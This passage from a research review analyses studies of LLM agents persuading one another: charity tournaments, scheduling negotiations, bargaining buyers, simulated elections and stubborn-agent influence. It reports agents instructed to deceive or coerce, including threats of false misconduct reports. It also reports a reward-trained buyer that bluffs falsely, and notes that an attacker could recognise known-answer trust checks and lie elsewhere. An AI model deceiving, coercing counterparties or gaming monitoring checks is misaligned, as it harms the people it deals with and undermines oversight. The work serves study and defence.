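If a holder gives away \$60, one game can't show whether the requester was persuasive or the holder was generous. A round robin can help separate these explanations because each requester meets the same holders. Suppose requesters X and Y get \$10 and \$14 from holder A, and \$60 and \$64 from holder B. Changing the holder moves the result by \$50, while changing the requester moves it by \$4. If instead X gets \$10 from A and \$64 from B, while Y gets \$60 from A and \$14 from B, the two requesters have the same average and the two holders have nearly the same average, so the result depends on which requester meets which holder.

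Sadab and colleagues applied this idea to all fifteen agents with a statistical model:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \beta f_{ijk} + r_i + h_j + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the share of the money that requester $i$ got from holder $j$ in their game number $k$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $f_{ijk}$ records which of two kinds of appeal the requester had to make, and $\beta$ is the effect of that choice. The requester's own effect is $r_i$, the holder's is $h_j$, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is whatever remains. The holder's share of the variance is

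$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance that one term contributes. The holder explained 47.2% of the variance, the requester 1.9% and the kind of appeal 0.1%. A second version of the calculation added a term for the pairing, which explained 3.0%.

Even then, 48% of the variance remained, so the same two agents often reached quite different results from one game to the next. The holder mattered far more than the requester but did not determine the result alone.

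The holder's lead also depends on which agents are in the tournament. Three holders gave away almost nothing, while two agents that the researchers had trained gave away a great deal. Including either group increases the differences between holders.

| Agents included | Variance explained by holder | Variance explained by requester |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 46.7% | 2.1% |
| Without the three toughest holders | 41.4% | 3.1% |
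| Without the two specially trained agents | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Without either group | 22.3% | 4.3% |

In the last row, the holder explains about five times as much as the requester, but this ratio is very uncertain (95% interval 1.4 to 8.9).

A factor that explains only a small share of the variance can still make a large difference in dollars. DeepSeek-R1, the most successful requester, raised an average of \$31.90 per game, more than twice Mistral-Nemo's \$14.60. Qwen3-8B averaged less, but technical failures ended half of its games as requester before it could ask. Holders' average losses ranged from \$0 to \$83.50. Variance is based on squared differences, so a range a quarter as wide contributes only about a sixteenth as much.

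### What the requesters tried

Before each message, requesters wrote down privately what strategy they had chosen. Sadab and colleagues sorted these notes for 8,999 messages.

| Declared strategy | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Gratitude and rapport | 35.5% |
| No clear label | 29.0% |
| Emotional appeal | 17.1% |
| Stressing the impact of a gift | 5.2% |
| Closing | 4.8% |
| Stressing urgency | 3.9% |
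| Telling a personal story | 3.3% |
| Appeal to reciprocity | 0.7% |
| Explicit logical argument | 0.6% |

Models giving everyday advice rely mostly on logic, but these requesters hardly used it, probably because a fundraiser with a made-up cause has no evidence to present. Requesters in the tournament declared logical argument as their strategy in only about 54 messages, too few to show whether logic works better than emotion. The share for gratitude is large partly because requesters have more reason to thank a holder that has just given them money.

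The researchers deliberately varied one feature of the appeal. In half of the games, the requester raised money for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group in a humanitarian crisis. Some research on charity suggests that people give more to a single named victim, although later studies dispute this. The instruction changed what requesters wrote, and they named a particular person in 80% of messages when raising money for one person and 44% when raising it for a group. Holders gave 19.8% of their money for one person and 22.0% for a group.

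A test may find no significant difference simply because it has too little data. Sadab and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the two appeals differ by at least a chosen amount and checks whether the data rule that out. They set the amount at 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, and the data ruled out a difference that large ($p = 0.016$).

The limit of 0.2 standard deviations is about \$6.50, nearly a third of the average transfer, so "equivalent" here means only that the choice of appeal didn't make a large difference. With a stricter limit of 0.15 standard deviations, about \$4.90, the test could not establish equivalence. The appeals also differed less than intended, because requesters often named someone even when they were supposed to be raising money for a group.

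### Refusing the first request

Holders mostly gave either nothing or a lot. In 47% of games the holder never gave anything, in 11% it gave everything, and in only 3% it gave more than half but not everything. If requesters gradually wore holders down, more games should have ended in that range.

The size of the first gift was a good predictor of the outcome. Holders whose first gift was \$5 or less lost everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between \$25 and \$50. Holders that refused the opening request more often also lost less overall (a rank correlation of −0.73). Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception. It refused only 27% of opening requests but lost 10.8% of its money, because its first gifts were small.

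All the holders had the same instructions, so Sadab and colleagues suspected that the tendency to refuse came from training. To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive conversations about charity, health, finance and other subjects. The model always played the persuader and saw almost no examples of refusing a request. When it played the holder after this training, it gave away 83.5% of its money, up from 12.4%, and it gave something on the first turn in 71% of games, up from 14%.

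The training seems to have had much less effect on its skill as a requester. The trained model raised 19.8% of holders' money, while the original raised about 18% in the games that technical failures didn't end. The comparison is rough because the two faced slightly different opponents. A company that trains a sales agent this way might therefore get one that gives away discounts but is little more persuasive. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on conversations that included refusals, so they can't be sure that the missing refusals caused the change.

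Training could also make a model refuse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, on 842 turns in which two of the toughest holders, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, gave nothing away, and its losses fell from 94.8% to 1.0%. They separately trained another copy of the original model on successful requesters' messages, then had the original and trained versions play one another.

| | Original holder gave | Trained holder gave |
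|---|---|---|
| Original requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

The trained requester had little room to improve on the original against a holder that already gave away nearly everything. Against two other small models, training raised the share of money it obtained from 43.6% to 68.0%, so better requests do bring in more money when the holder neither gives away nearly everything anyway nor refuses every request.

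The trained holder may have learned to refuse everybody, because all of its examples came from games in which the holder gave nothing. Similarly, a version of Llama trained only to resist persuasion rejected nearly every correction. Nobody tested whether the holder would still approve a refund that a customer was owed, which an agent that controls a budget also has to do.

### What the 2% leaves out

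The requester's 2% share of the variance measures how much these fifteen requesters differed from one another. If all fifteen had made the same pitch, that share would have been zero, even if the pitch had doubled what holders gave. The requesters had almost identical prompts, and nobody had optimised any of them against these holders. They also had no documents to show and no way to make a binding promise, either of which might have given them more influence.

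The content of the messages predicted more than the requester's identity did. Sadab and colleagues measured seven features, including length, urgency and direct requests for money. These features and the kind of appeal together explained 14% of the variance when entered into the analysis first, but the seven features added only 3.6% after the identities of both agents were entered. Neither figure isolates the effect of the messages, because a holder that keeps giving prolongs the game and so gives the requester more chances to ask.

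The holder's share has a similar problem. The instructions "keep as much as possible" and "donate if it is reasonable" conflict, and models may resolve this differently. Claude Opus 4.6 gave away 30%, which could mean it was easy to persuade or that it considered a donation reasonable. Running the tournament with a neutral prompt would help separate these explanations, but the researchers haven't done this.

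### Arranging a meeting

Smith and colleagues gave requesters very different instructions, so their scheduling test could detect effects that a comparison of similar requesters would miss. Two assistants arrange a one-hour meeting for two team leads. Each assistant sees only its own user's calendar, which has eight slots. Each user's preferred slot clashes with an entry in the other's calendar, and only one slot suits both.

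In the baseline, each assistant proposes its user's preferred slot and describes the calendar honestly. In the other conditions, one assistant has instructions to win its preferred slot by persuading without making anything up, by deceiving, or by coercing. The coercive assistant has tools to file a bad review of the other user or a misconduct report about the other assistant. An assistant scores 1 for its user's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting.

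| Condition | Won preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

The persuading assistant won its preferred slot much more often, but failed negotiations cancelled out the gain. The other assistant's average score would have fallen from about 0.48 to about 0.14 on the same scale, because it lost out both when the persuader won and when the two failed to agree.

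Much of this effect may come from the persuading assistant's reluctance to change slots. Its prompt told it to hold its preferred slot unless something really changed the situation, while the baseline prompt did not. In every run without a deal, the persuading assistant held its preferred slot to the end. Measuring what the arguments added would require another condition in which the assistant holds out just as firmly but gives no reasons.

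Coercive assistants were not allowed to argue about the substance at all, yet they won their slot in more than half of the runs. Either the threats worked or refusing to budge was enough. (These runs allowed only eight messages instead of twelve, so they probably overstate how often coercion ends without a deal.)

The results again depended heavily on the other assistant. Under persuasion, GPT-5.4 mini gave up the slot in 62% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 1%. Claude offered the slot that suited both users in 94% of runs, but the persuader often refused it, and 62% of their negotiations failed. Under deception, however, Claude gave up the slot in 53% of runs. An assistant can't see the other user's calendar, so it can't check a claim such as "she has no other free hour this week". Giving way may be a reasonable response to that claim, and being tougher would not by itself reveal that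 it was false.

The same paper tested agents that review requests for approval. Persuasion, deception and coercion all raised approval rates overall, and deception raised them the most.

In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, agents accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for human players. Instructions to one side could also change results. Prompting agents to propose deals that favoured themselves raised their win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and prompting them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Winning also depends on how players move their troops, so win rates are less direct evidence about persuasion than an agreed price or meeting slot.

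### A buyer that learned to open low

Training against a live opponent shows how much a better bargainer can gain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters on 802 products. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model that could not sell below cost. For each deal, the buyer's reward was

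$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget, $P$ is the price and $C$ is the seller's cost. Buying at cost earns 1 if the budget is above cost, and paying the whole budget earns 0. Ending without a deal also earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1.

The buyer's behaviour changed in four stages. It first learned to open with much lower offers, a bargaining technique called anchoring, in which the first number pulls later ones towards it. Its offers then became so low that sellers kept walking away. Next it raised its opening offers a little and began to reach deals again. Finally it lowered them once more, but kept the seller talking longer and still closed about 90% of possible deals.

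On 128 new products, the trained buyer captured 83.9% of the surplus in the deals it made, compared with 23.9% for the untrained version and 43.8% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. The trained buyer also beat the other buyers against a GPT-5.4 seller it had not encountered before, though by a smaller margin. Speakers differed much more here than the 2% in the money tournament might suggest. Here, both buyer and seller could gain from a deal, whereas a holder in the tournament could only lose money by agreeing.

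In one example, the buyer has a budget of \$56 for a beauty product listed at \$70. The untrained buyer opens at \$50 and soon offers its whole budget. The trained buyer opens at \$10, raises its offer to \$25 and then \$30, and writes "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepts.

Liu and colleagues call this sophisticated persuasion, but it is also false, because the buyer could have paid \$26 more. Human negotiators often bluff like this, and many people consider it fair play, but it counts as deception under the scheduling study's definitions. The reward did not discourage it, because the formula depends only on prices and budgets.

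It's also unclear how much the wording contributed, because the trained buyer made different offers as well as writing different messages, and the researchers didn't test the same offers with plain wording. Other evidence suggests that the numbers alone can strongly affect the deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. The final agreement followed the first proposed price much more closely than it followed what the agents valued.

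Some agents in that study also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, which should have helped them choose what to offer and what to ask for in return. They understood the list but often used it to please the other side. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. Requiring agents to state what they would give and what they wanted back did not make the final deals more efficient.

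### Begging, insults and assigned emotions

Liu and colleagues also tested buyers against sellers with different bargaining styles. The begging seller pleaded for a higher price, the insulting one used threats and harsh language, and the unyielding one refused nearly every offer. The table shows how much of the surplus each buyer captured.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Kimi K2 Thinking |
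|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 83.9% | 43.8% | 37.0% |
| Begging | 69.9% | 41.9% | 33.6% |
| Insulting | 50.1% | 13.9% | 11.0% |
| Unyielding | 13.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The table doesn't really support the researchers' claim that general-purpose models show "artificial empathy" towards the begging seller. GPT-5.4 did only about two percentage points worse against a begging seller than against a neutral one, while the trained buyer did fourteen points worse. Buyers did far worse against sellers who insulted them, and worst against sellers who refused to move. The prompts may have changed the sellers' prices as well as their language, so even these differences don't isolate the effect of emotion.

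In a related experiment, *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) assigned both buyers and sellers one of five emotions or none, using five models, most of them now old. Happy buyers reached a deal in 28.9% of negotiations, neutral ones in 15.3% and angry ones in 0.4%. The rates are low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so the right outcome was no deal.

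Sellers lowered their prices nearly three times as fast for angry buyers as for happy ones, but the angry buyers rejected almost everything. Happy buyers got an average discount of 10.1%, slightly more than neutral buyers' 8.6%. Fearful buyers got 17.4% when they reached a deal, but they did so in only 3.5% of negotiations. The assigned emotion therefore mostly changed the buyer's own behavior, whereas an emotional appeal is meant to change the listener's. *EvoEmo* (2025) reports that emotional strategies that were evolved to counter other models significantly changed the results of price negotiations, so tests with a fixed emotion may understate what emotional tactics can achieve.

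### Appeals to fairness and threats

Agents that share resources repeatedly can also argue that a division is fair. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied pairs of agents that drew on a common pool of resources for four rounds. Each agent had private projects that needed different mixes of resources, and could send up to five messages per round before choosing what to buy. If the two together asked for more of a resource than the pool held, neither earned anything that round.

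A model judge found an appeal to fairness in 17.4% of the 2,880 rounds and threatening language in 2.4%. The figure for threats is uncertain because people checked the judge's labels on only 40 rounds, and a sample of that size would normally contain about one threat.

These counts don't show whether either tactic worked, because the researchers did not compare the same negotiation with and without it. The results for equal splits suggest that aiming for fairness can lead to a worse deal. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. The agents' projects had different needs, so an unequal split would often have produced a better joint result. In one pair of models, showing each agent the other's projects cut the rate of these suboptimal equal splits from 5.0% to 1.7%. Those agents had apparently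 split equally partly because neither knew what the other needed.

Talking still helped a lot. When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18% for pairs that couldn't. Agents described their own projects in more than half of the rounds, so exchanging information may account for much of the gain. But the judge found that agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of rounds, sometimes after proposing it themselves.

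### Fixing the price before writing the message

To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter has to stop it from changing the offer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, do this in TERMS-Bench, a test in which a language model bargains with a simulated opponent. A set of formulas decides whether the opponent accepts, walks away or makes a new offer. Its next price is roughly

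$$p_k = p_{k-1} - \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - r) + \varepsilon_k$$

where $p_{k-1}$ is its last price, $r$ is its private limit and $\varepsilon_k$ is a little random noise. The fraction $\lambda$ determines how far it moves towards its limit. A seller that asks \$80, has a limit of \$50 and concedes a fifth of the distance will next ask about \$74. The fraction depends on the seller's urgency, its hidden attitude and how much the other side has been conceding.

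GPT-5.2 writes the message that accompanies the offer only after the formulas have set the price. The program chooses a mood and a posture for the message, such as friendly or pressing, but these never change the offer, so a warm message and a hostile one can come with the same price.

Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations. In some, the opponent's wording gave useful clues to its attitude, and in others the clues were muted. All thirteen captured less of the surplus with the useful clues than with the muted ones, even though an agent that knows its opponent is inclined to give way can hold out for a better price. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically significant for nine of the thirteen.

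Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly wording led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining erratic. This is plausible, but the penalty is an average over different kinds of message, so it doesn't show which wording was responsible. The penalty is also small compared with the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69.4% of the surplus overall and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro captured 52.2%, although both closed more than 99% of possible deals.

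The design tests only how wording affects the model as a listener. The formulas respond to offers, so even an excellent argument from the model can't lower the price. When the researchers used prices from real Amazon products, the penalty shrank for all eleven models they retested. Those agents could see a public reference price, which gave them a firmer basis for bargaining than the opponent's tone.

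## Simulated societies and agents in the open

Debates and negotiations usually involve a few agents making one decision. In a simulated society, up to several dozen agents post, vote or share a resource over many rounds, and they partly choose whom to answer. This setup is closer to how agents might meet on the internet, but the effect of any one message is harder to trace.

### An election on a copy of Twitter

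*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated an election on a platform modelled on Twitter. Sixteen voters and two candidates with opposing views could post, reply and like every hour of a simulated working day. Another agent supplied the news, including two scandals about whichever candidate was ahead. The voters had randomly assigned political views and personalities, and kept diaries that served as their memory from one day to the next.

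In 11 simulations, the agents wrote about 43,000 posts and comments. A model judge tagged these messages using the list of 25 techniques from the *Among Them* study, applying 125,254 tags in total, or nearly three per message. Appeals to credibility were the most common, with 18,126 tags, followed by appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, vagueness and distraction. The candidates relied heavily on vagueness and distraction.

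Information overload was absent from one of the two sets of runs. This shows little about whether the agents would have used it in longer messages, because no message could exceed 280 characters, or about 50 words. An agent could still have flooded the feed with short posts, but a judge that labels each message separately would not detect that. The limit may also have raised the count for vagueness, since a 50-word description of a policy has to leave out most of the details.

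In some runs, voters began demanding "ink", apparently meaning signed, written commitments. "No ink, no vote" became a slogan, and eventually most messages were about it. One agent replied that the ink existed and gave a day and an hour. The agents had clearly picked up one another's language, but the slogan's spread doesn't show that it changed any votes.

The election results don't show which tactics worked either. Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its elections in one set of runs, but only two of six in the other, where it faced GPT-4.1 mini every time. With so few elections, Bao could not tell whether Gemini was the better candidate or won by chance.

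### Leaders who appeal to emotion

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents share a resource that grows back, like fish in a lake. Each agent decides privately how much to take, and the simulation ends early if the stock runs out. The stock doubles on average after each harvest, up to a maximum of 100 units. When the stock is full, eight agents can take 6.25 units each, leaving 50, and it will usually recover.

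Some groups had no leader, some had a fixed one, and some elected a leader in each of up to six cycles. The leaders' personas ranged from altruistic to competitive. Across all the models tested, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without a leader and survived 128.6% longer. They also did better than the average group with a fixed leader, but not better than those with a good one. When GPT-4o agents were told to be honest, groups harvested 179 units with elected leaders, 221 with a fixed "prosocial" leader, who wants the group to do well, and 101 with a fixed competitive one.

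A model judge then classified the fixed leaders' statements. The table shows the share of each kind of appeal for GPT-4o leaders when they were told to be honest and when they were allowed to deceive.

| Leader | Honest: logic | Honest: emotion | Honest: credibility | Deceptive: logic | Deceptive: emotion | Deceptive: credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 52% | 20% | 28% | 68% | 8% | 24% |
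| Altruistic | 51% | 22% | 26% | 68% | 20% | 11% |
| Individualistic | 76% | 11% | 13% | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| Competitive | 70% | 10% | 20% | 71% | 15% | 13% |

With honest instructions, the two leaders who wanted to benefit the group used more emotional and credibility appeals than the self-interested ones. The persona prompt determined both how a leader spoke and how much it took, so this difference doesn't show that the appeals made the groups cooperate. The competitive leader took about 35 of the 50 units that the whole group could safely take per cycle, which would have ruined most groups even if the leader had said nothing.

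The results for deceptive leaders also count against that conclusion. Prosocial leaders who were allowed to deceive used fewer emotional appeals than competitive ones (8% versus 15%), yet their groups harvested about twice as much. To find out what the appeals contributed, researchers would have to change only a leader's wording while keeping its policy and harvest the same, much as Li and colleagues did with players' messages in Werewolf.

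### Measuring beliefs after every round

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* tracks what listeners believe as well as what persuaders write. The researchers ran 4,400 simulations on networks of 18 to 42 agents, linked in the same pattern as real Twitter users. The simulations covered two set-ups, five networks, four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) and 55 policy statements (for example, that governments should tax carbon emissions). Each combination ran twice.

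One set-up has a single persuader that promotes the statement, and the other adds a second persuader that argues against it. Persuaders keep the same position throughout. In each of ten rounds, the persuaders post first. The other agents then read a feed of up to ten posts, with some of the replies, and choose actions such as commenting, reposting or liking.

After each round, the researchers ask every listener how far it agrees with the statement, with seven options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They don't simply record the chosen option. They read the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to each option $k$ and calculate

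$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k \, \frac{k-1}{6}$$

The score $b$ is 0 for certain strong disagreement, 0.5 for neutrality and 1 for certain strong agreement. For example, suppose a listener gives 50% to "neutral", 30% to "lean to agree" and 20% to "somewhat agree". Its score is

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{3}{6} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.62$$

If the probabilities later change to 40%, 30% and 30%, the score rises to 0.65, although "neutral" is still the most likely answer. The probe can therefore detect small shifts that a single answer would not show.

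### One persuader against two

With one persuader, listeners generally moved towards its position. In the GPT-4o runs, 53.4% of listeners moved at least 0.10 towards agreeing with the statement and ended up in favour of it. With two persuaders, average opinion ended much closer to the model's answer when it had no persona and no discussion. GPT-4o listeners then most often started near neutral and swung back and forth (57.8%, about three times the share with one persuader). The share of listeners that ended up opposed rose from 4.5% to 25.5%.

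However, none of the listeners started out opposed to the single persuader. The researchers based each listener's starting opinion on its distance from the persuader in the network, and described even the most distant listeners as neutral. These runs therefore don't show how well one persuader does against real disagreement.

In the most densely connected network of agents, only 22–52% of listeners moved towards a lone persuader, compared with 69–83% in the sparser ones. The researchers conclude that density weakens persuasion from one source. But nearly all listeners in the densest network started out somewhat or strongly in favour, which left them less room to move.

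To see how persuasion spreads, the researchers counted each listener's exposures in every round. An exposure was direct if the listener saw the persuader's own post, and relayed if the listener saw the same position from another listener who already leaned toward it. They then estimated how much the belief score changed with each additional exposure. With two persuaders, the estimates were as follows.

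| Exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, for the statement | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Direct, against it | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
| Relayed, for the statement | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Relayed, against it | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

These numbers are tiny, but a listener saw about 50 direct posts from each side. Over ten rounds, the direct posts were associated with a total movement of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the first persuader and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the second. Relayed messages were associated with much less movement, except in Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a relayed message against the statement was associated with as much movement as a direct one. An agent can apparently pass persuasion on without being told to persuade. The researchers treat all these figures as associations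 because they did not assign exposures at random.

With one persuader, the listeners' opinions shifted overall, but additional exposures to its posts predicted almost no further shift. This fits the experiments in which a single assertion had most of the effect and repetitions added little. It could also mean that something other than the posts changed the listeners' opinions, and a run with no persuader would help rule that out.

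### What a transcript leaves out

As noted earlier, only 72.7% of the tactics that persuaders planned reached the text. Studies that rely on listeners' replies can also mislead, because the replies showed much less opinion change than the probe found. Only 0.18% of listeners' messages stated a reversal of opinion and 0.11% a hardening, while 12.4% expressed some softening.

Part of the gap is unsurprising because the researchers counted a score as rising or falling once it had changed by 0.10, which is less than one step (0.17) on the seven-point scale. An agent that has moved from neutral to slightly less neutral has little change to report. The probe is also limited, since a shift in the probabilities of the seven options may not affect anything the agent later does.

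Listeners can also sound persuaded when they are not. By the second or third round, 94% of listeners' messages used a Cialdini principle that a persuader had already used. But there are only six principles, and the GPT persuaders relied mainly on commitment and social proof, so much of this overlap could be chance.

Many actions involve no text. With one persuader, 76–80% of GPT-4.1 listeners' actions were likes. A like can push a post up other agents' feeds and may influence them that way, but it leaves no text to tag.

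Studies based only on transcripts, such as *ElecTwit* and *Among Them*, can show which tactics agents use but not which ones change listeners' opinions. To find out which tactics work, researchers need a record of what each listener saw and a measure of its opinion before and after. Ideally, they would also vary the messages at random.

### One agent that never updates

A simple model of opinion shows why persistence might matter more than tactics. In the DeGroot model, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions:

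$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is agent $j$'s opinion in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives it. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose three of the agents from the earlier example estimate how many hours the training run needs. The training agent says 380, the evaluation agent 200 and the data agent 260. If each agent weights all three estimates equally, they agree on the average, 280, after one round. Now suppose the training agent never updates its estimate.

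| Round | Training agent | Evaluation agent | Data agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 380 | 200 | 260 |
| 1 | 380 | 280 | 280 |
| 2 | 380 | 313 | 313 |
| 3 | 380 | 336 | 336 |
| 5 | 380 | 360 | 360 |
| 10 | 380 | 377 | 377 |

The remaining gap shrinks by a third in every round, so the other two end up accepting 380. The training agent wins without offering any evidence, and it would also win if the true figure were 200. The others make the double-counting mistake described earlier.

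Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analysed this weakness with an extension called the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents remain attached to their first opinions:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\Big[\alpha\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

The agent's first opinion is $s_i$, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the agent holds on to that opinion. The number $\alpha$ is the weight the agent gives its current opinion compared with its neighbours' opinions.

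If the evaluation and data agents give a quarter of the weight to their first estimates ($\gamma = 0.25$) and otherwise average as before, they settle at about 298 and 313. The training agent no longer pulls them all the way to its own estimate, but the group's average is still 330 instead of 280. The training agent's estimate carries two thirds of the weight in that average, twice its fair share. The group never agrees, because the other two agents keep giving weight to their first estimates.

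The attacker's influence also depends on its position in the network. With the same settings and six agents, Abedini and colleagues' formulas give a stubborn agent 72% of the final average if every message passes through it, 40% if everyone talks to everyone, and 29% if it can reach the others only through an honest agent in the middle. Adding honest agents reduces the last two shares towards zero, but an attacker in the middle keeps at least two thirds however large the group becomes.

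### Do language models average their opinions?

Abedini and colleagues tested the theory on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Groups of four to eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and stated how likely they thought each option was. One agent received a random wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it. The others argued in ordinary language, and the researchers later fitted the equation to their stated beliefs.

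The fitted equation explained 85–98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it only to data through round seven, it still explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three rounds. That is a good result, but opinions in these groups usually settle within ten rounds, so predicting no change after round seven might also do well.

Findings differ on which equation fits. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) reports that the Claude and GPT agents it tested gave almost no weight to their first opinions and built on their latest ones. This behavior matches the DeGroot model, in which one stubborn agent eventually brings the others to its opinion.

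Averaging also can't explain all model behavior. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) shows that under either equation, opinions can't move outside the group's starting range. Yet in the Ship of Theseus debates, Mistral agents that all began by disagreeing with a statement drifted towards agreeing with it. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) explains that a language model has no stored opinion for a rule to update.

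Agents can also shift a group's opinion by misreading one another. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with very little stubbornness and an average opinion of 0.50 should have settled near 0.50. Groups running on GPT-5.4 did, but those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled at 0.15 and those on Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. The study attributes these shifts to small errors in how the agents read one another's positions. If a model always errs in the same direction, the errors add up over many rounds, and the group appears to have been persuaded even though no agent argued for the position it reached.

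### Stubborn agents can also divide a group

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that when stubborn agents made up a tenth of the population, the average opinion moved little, but far fewer groups reached consensus. The consensus rate fell from 100% to 0% for a Llama model, from 91.4% to 9.9% for a Mistral model and from 91.4% to 70.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Some of this drop may be almost automatic, because if the stubborn agents count as members, the group can reach consensus only by fully adopting their position. Still, the small change in the average contradicts the DeGroot prediction that everyone else eventually gives in. It fits better with listeners that stay attached to their first opinions, or with models that have strong leanings of their own.

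The two results matter for different kinds of group. One stubborn member could stop a group that must agree before it can act, but may have little effect on a group that acts on its average or majority opinion. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents that preferred different colours had to agree on one. Groups were more likely to agree when their members made fewer stubborn moves, and some agents pleaded with holdouts: "LLM 11, this is the critical moment." But the flexibility that earned ChatGPT the highest payoff in this game would be a weakness in a group with a dishonest member.

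Abedini and colleagues propose adjusting trust instead of making every agent more stubborn. The system's operator occasionally inserts questions with known answers and gives less weight to agents that get them wrong. They report that this protects groups from attackers while letting honest members cooperate. The result also supports keeping records of agents' past accuracy. However, the method needs a central operator and questions with known answers, and an attacker that could recognize the test questions could answer them correctly and lie on the others.

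### Pushing an agent towards extremes

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares changing an agent's mind, as the stubborn agents above try to do, with making an agent more extreme about something it already believes. The researchers gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 3,309 personas based on respondents to a US social survey. A second copy of the model, the influencer, then talked with each persona for 30 turns.

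The influencer pushed either a belief that mattered to the persona (e.g. spending time outdoors improves well-being) or one that didn't (e.g. mountains are more inspiring than beaches). In control conversations, it discussed the same beliefs without pushing them. Every five turns, the researchers asked how important the belief was, how the persona felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war. They left these questions out of the conversation history.

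To compare the two kinds of belief, they calculated

$$\Delta = (R_U - R_C) - (P_U - P_C)$$

where $R$ is the score for the important belief and $P$ the score for the unimportant one. The subscript $U$ marks conversations in which the influencer pushed the belief and $C$ marks the controls. Pushing raised the scores for both kinds of belief, but it raised them more for important ones on all six measures. Scores also rose for a related belief that the influencer had not targeted.

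The gap was there from the first measurement, probably because the first few messages had already had an effect. Seckin and colleagues think personas already cared more about the important belief, but the controls discussed the same belief, so that difference should cancel out.

The researchers also compared seven tactics on important beliefs:

- stirring up emotion
- offering emotional support
- empowering the persona
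- agreeing with it
- flattering it
- criticising its opponents
- making claims without regard to evidence

All the tactics raised the scores above the control, and none was best on every measure. Criticising opponents led agents to commit the most time and to be the most accepting of violence. Some agents confused supporters with opponents, which is the only reason this tactic seemed to increase hostility towards opponents less than other tactics did.

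"Radicalisation" is a strong word for these results. A model that says it would go to war over the value of fresh air may be playing along with an intense conversation. Rewording the question about war changed the answers, and some agents replied that they were neutral AI systems with no money to give. The effect spread to related beliefs, which suggests that the scores did not just inflate at random, but an agent playing an enthusiast could produce the same pattern. The main result held in two other open models.

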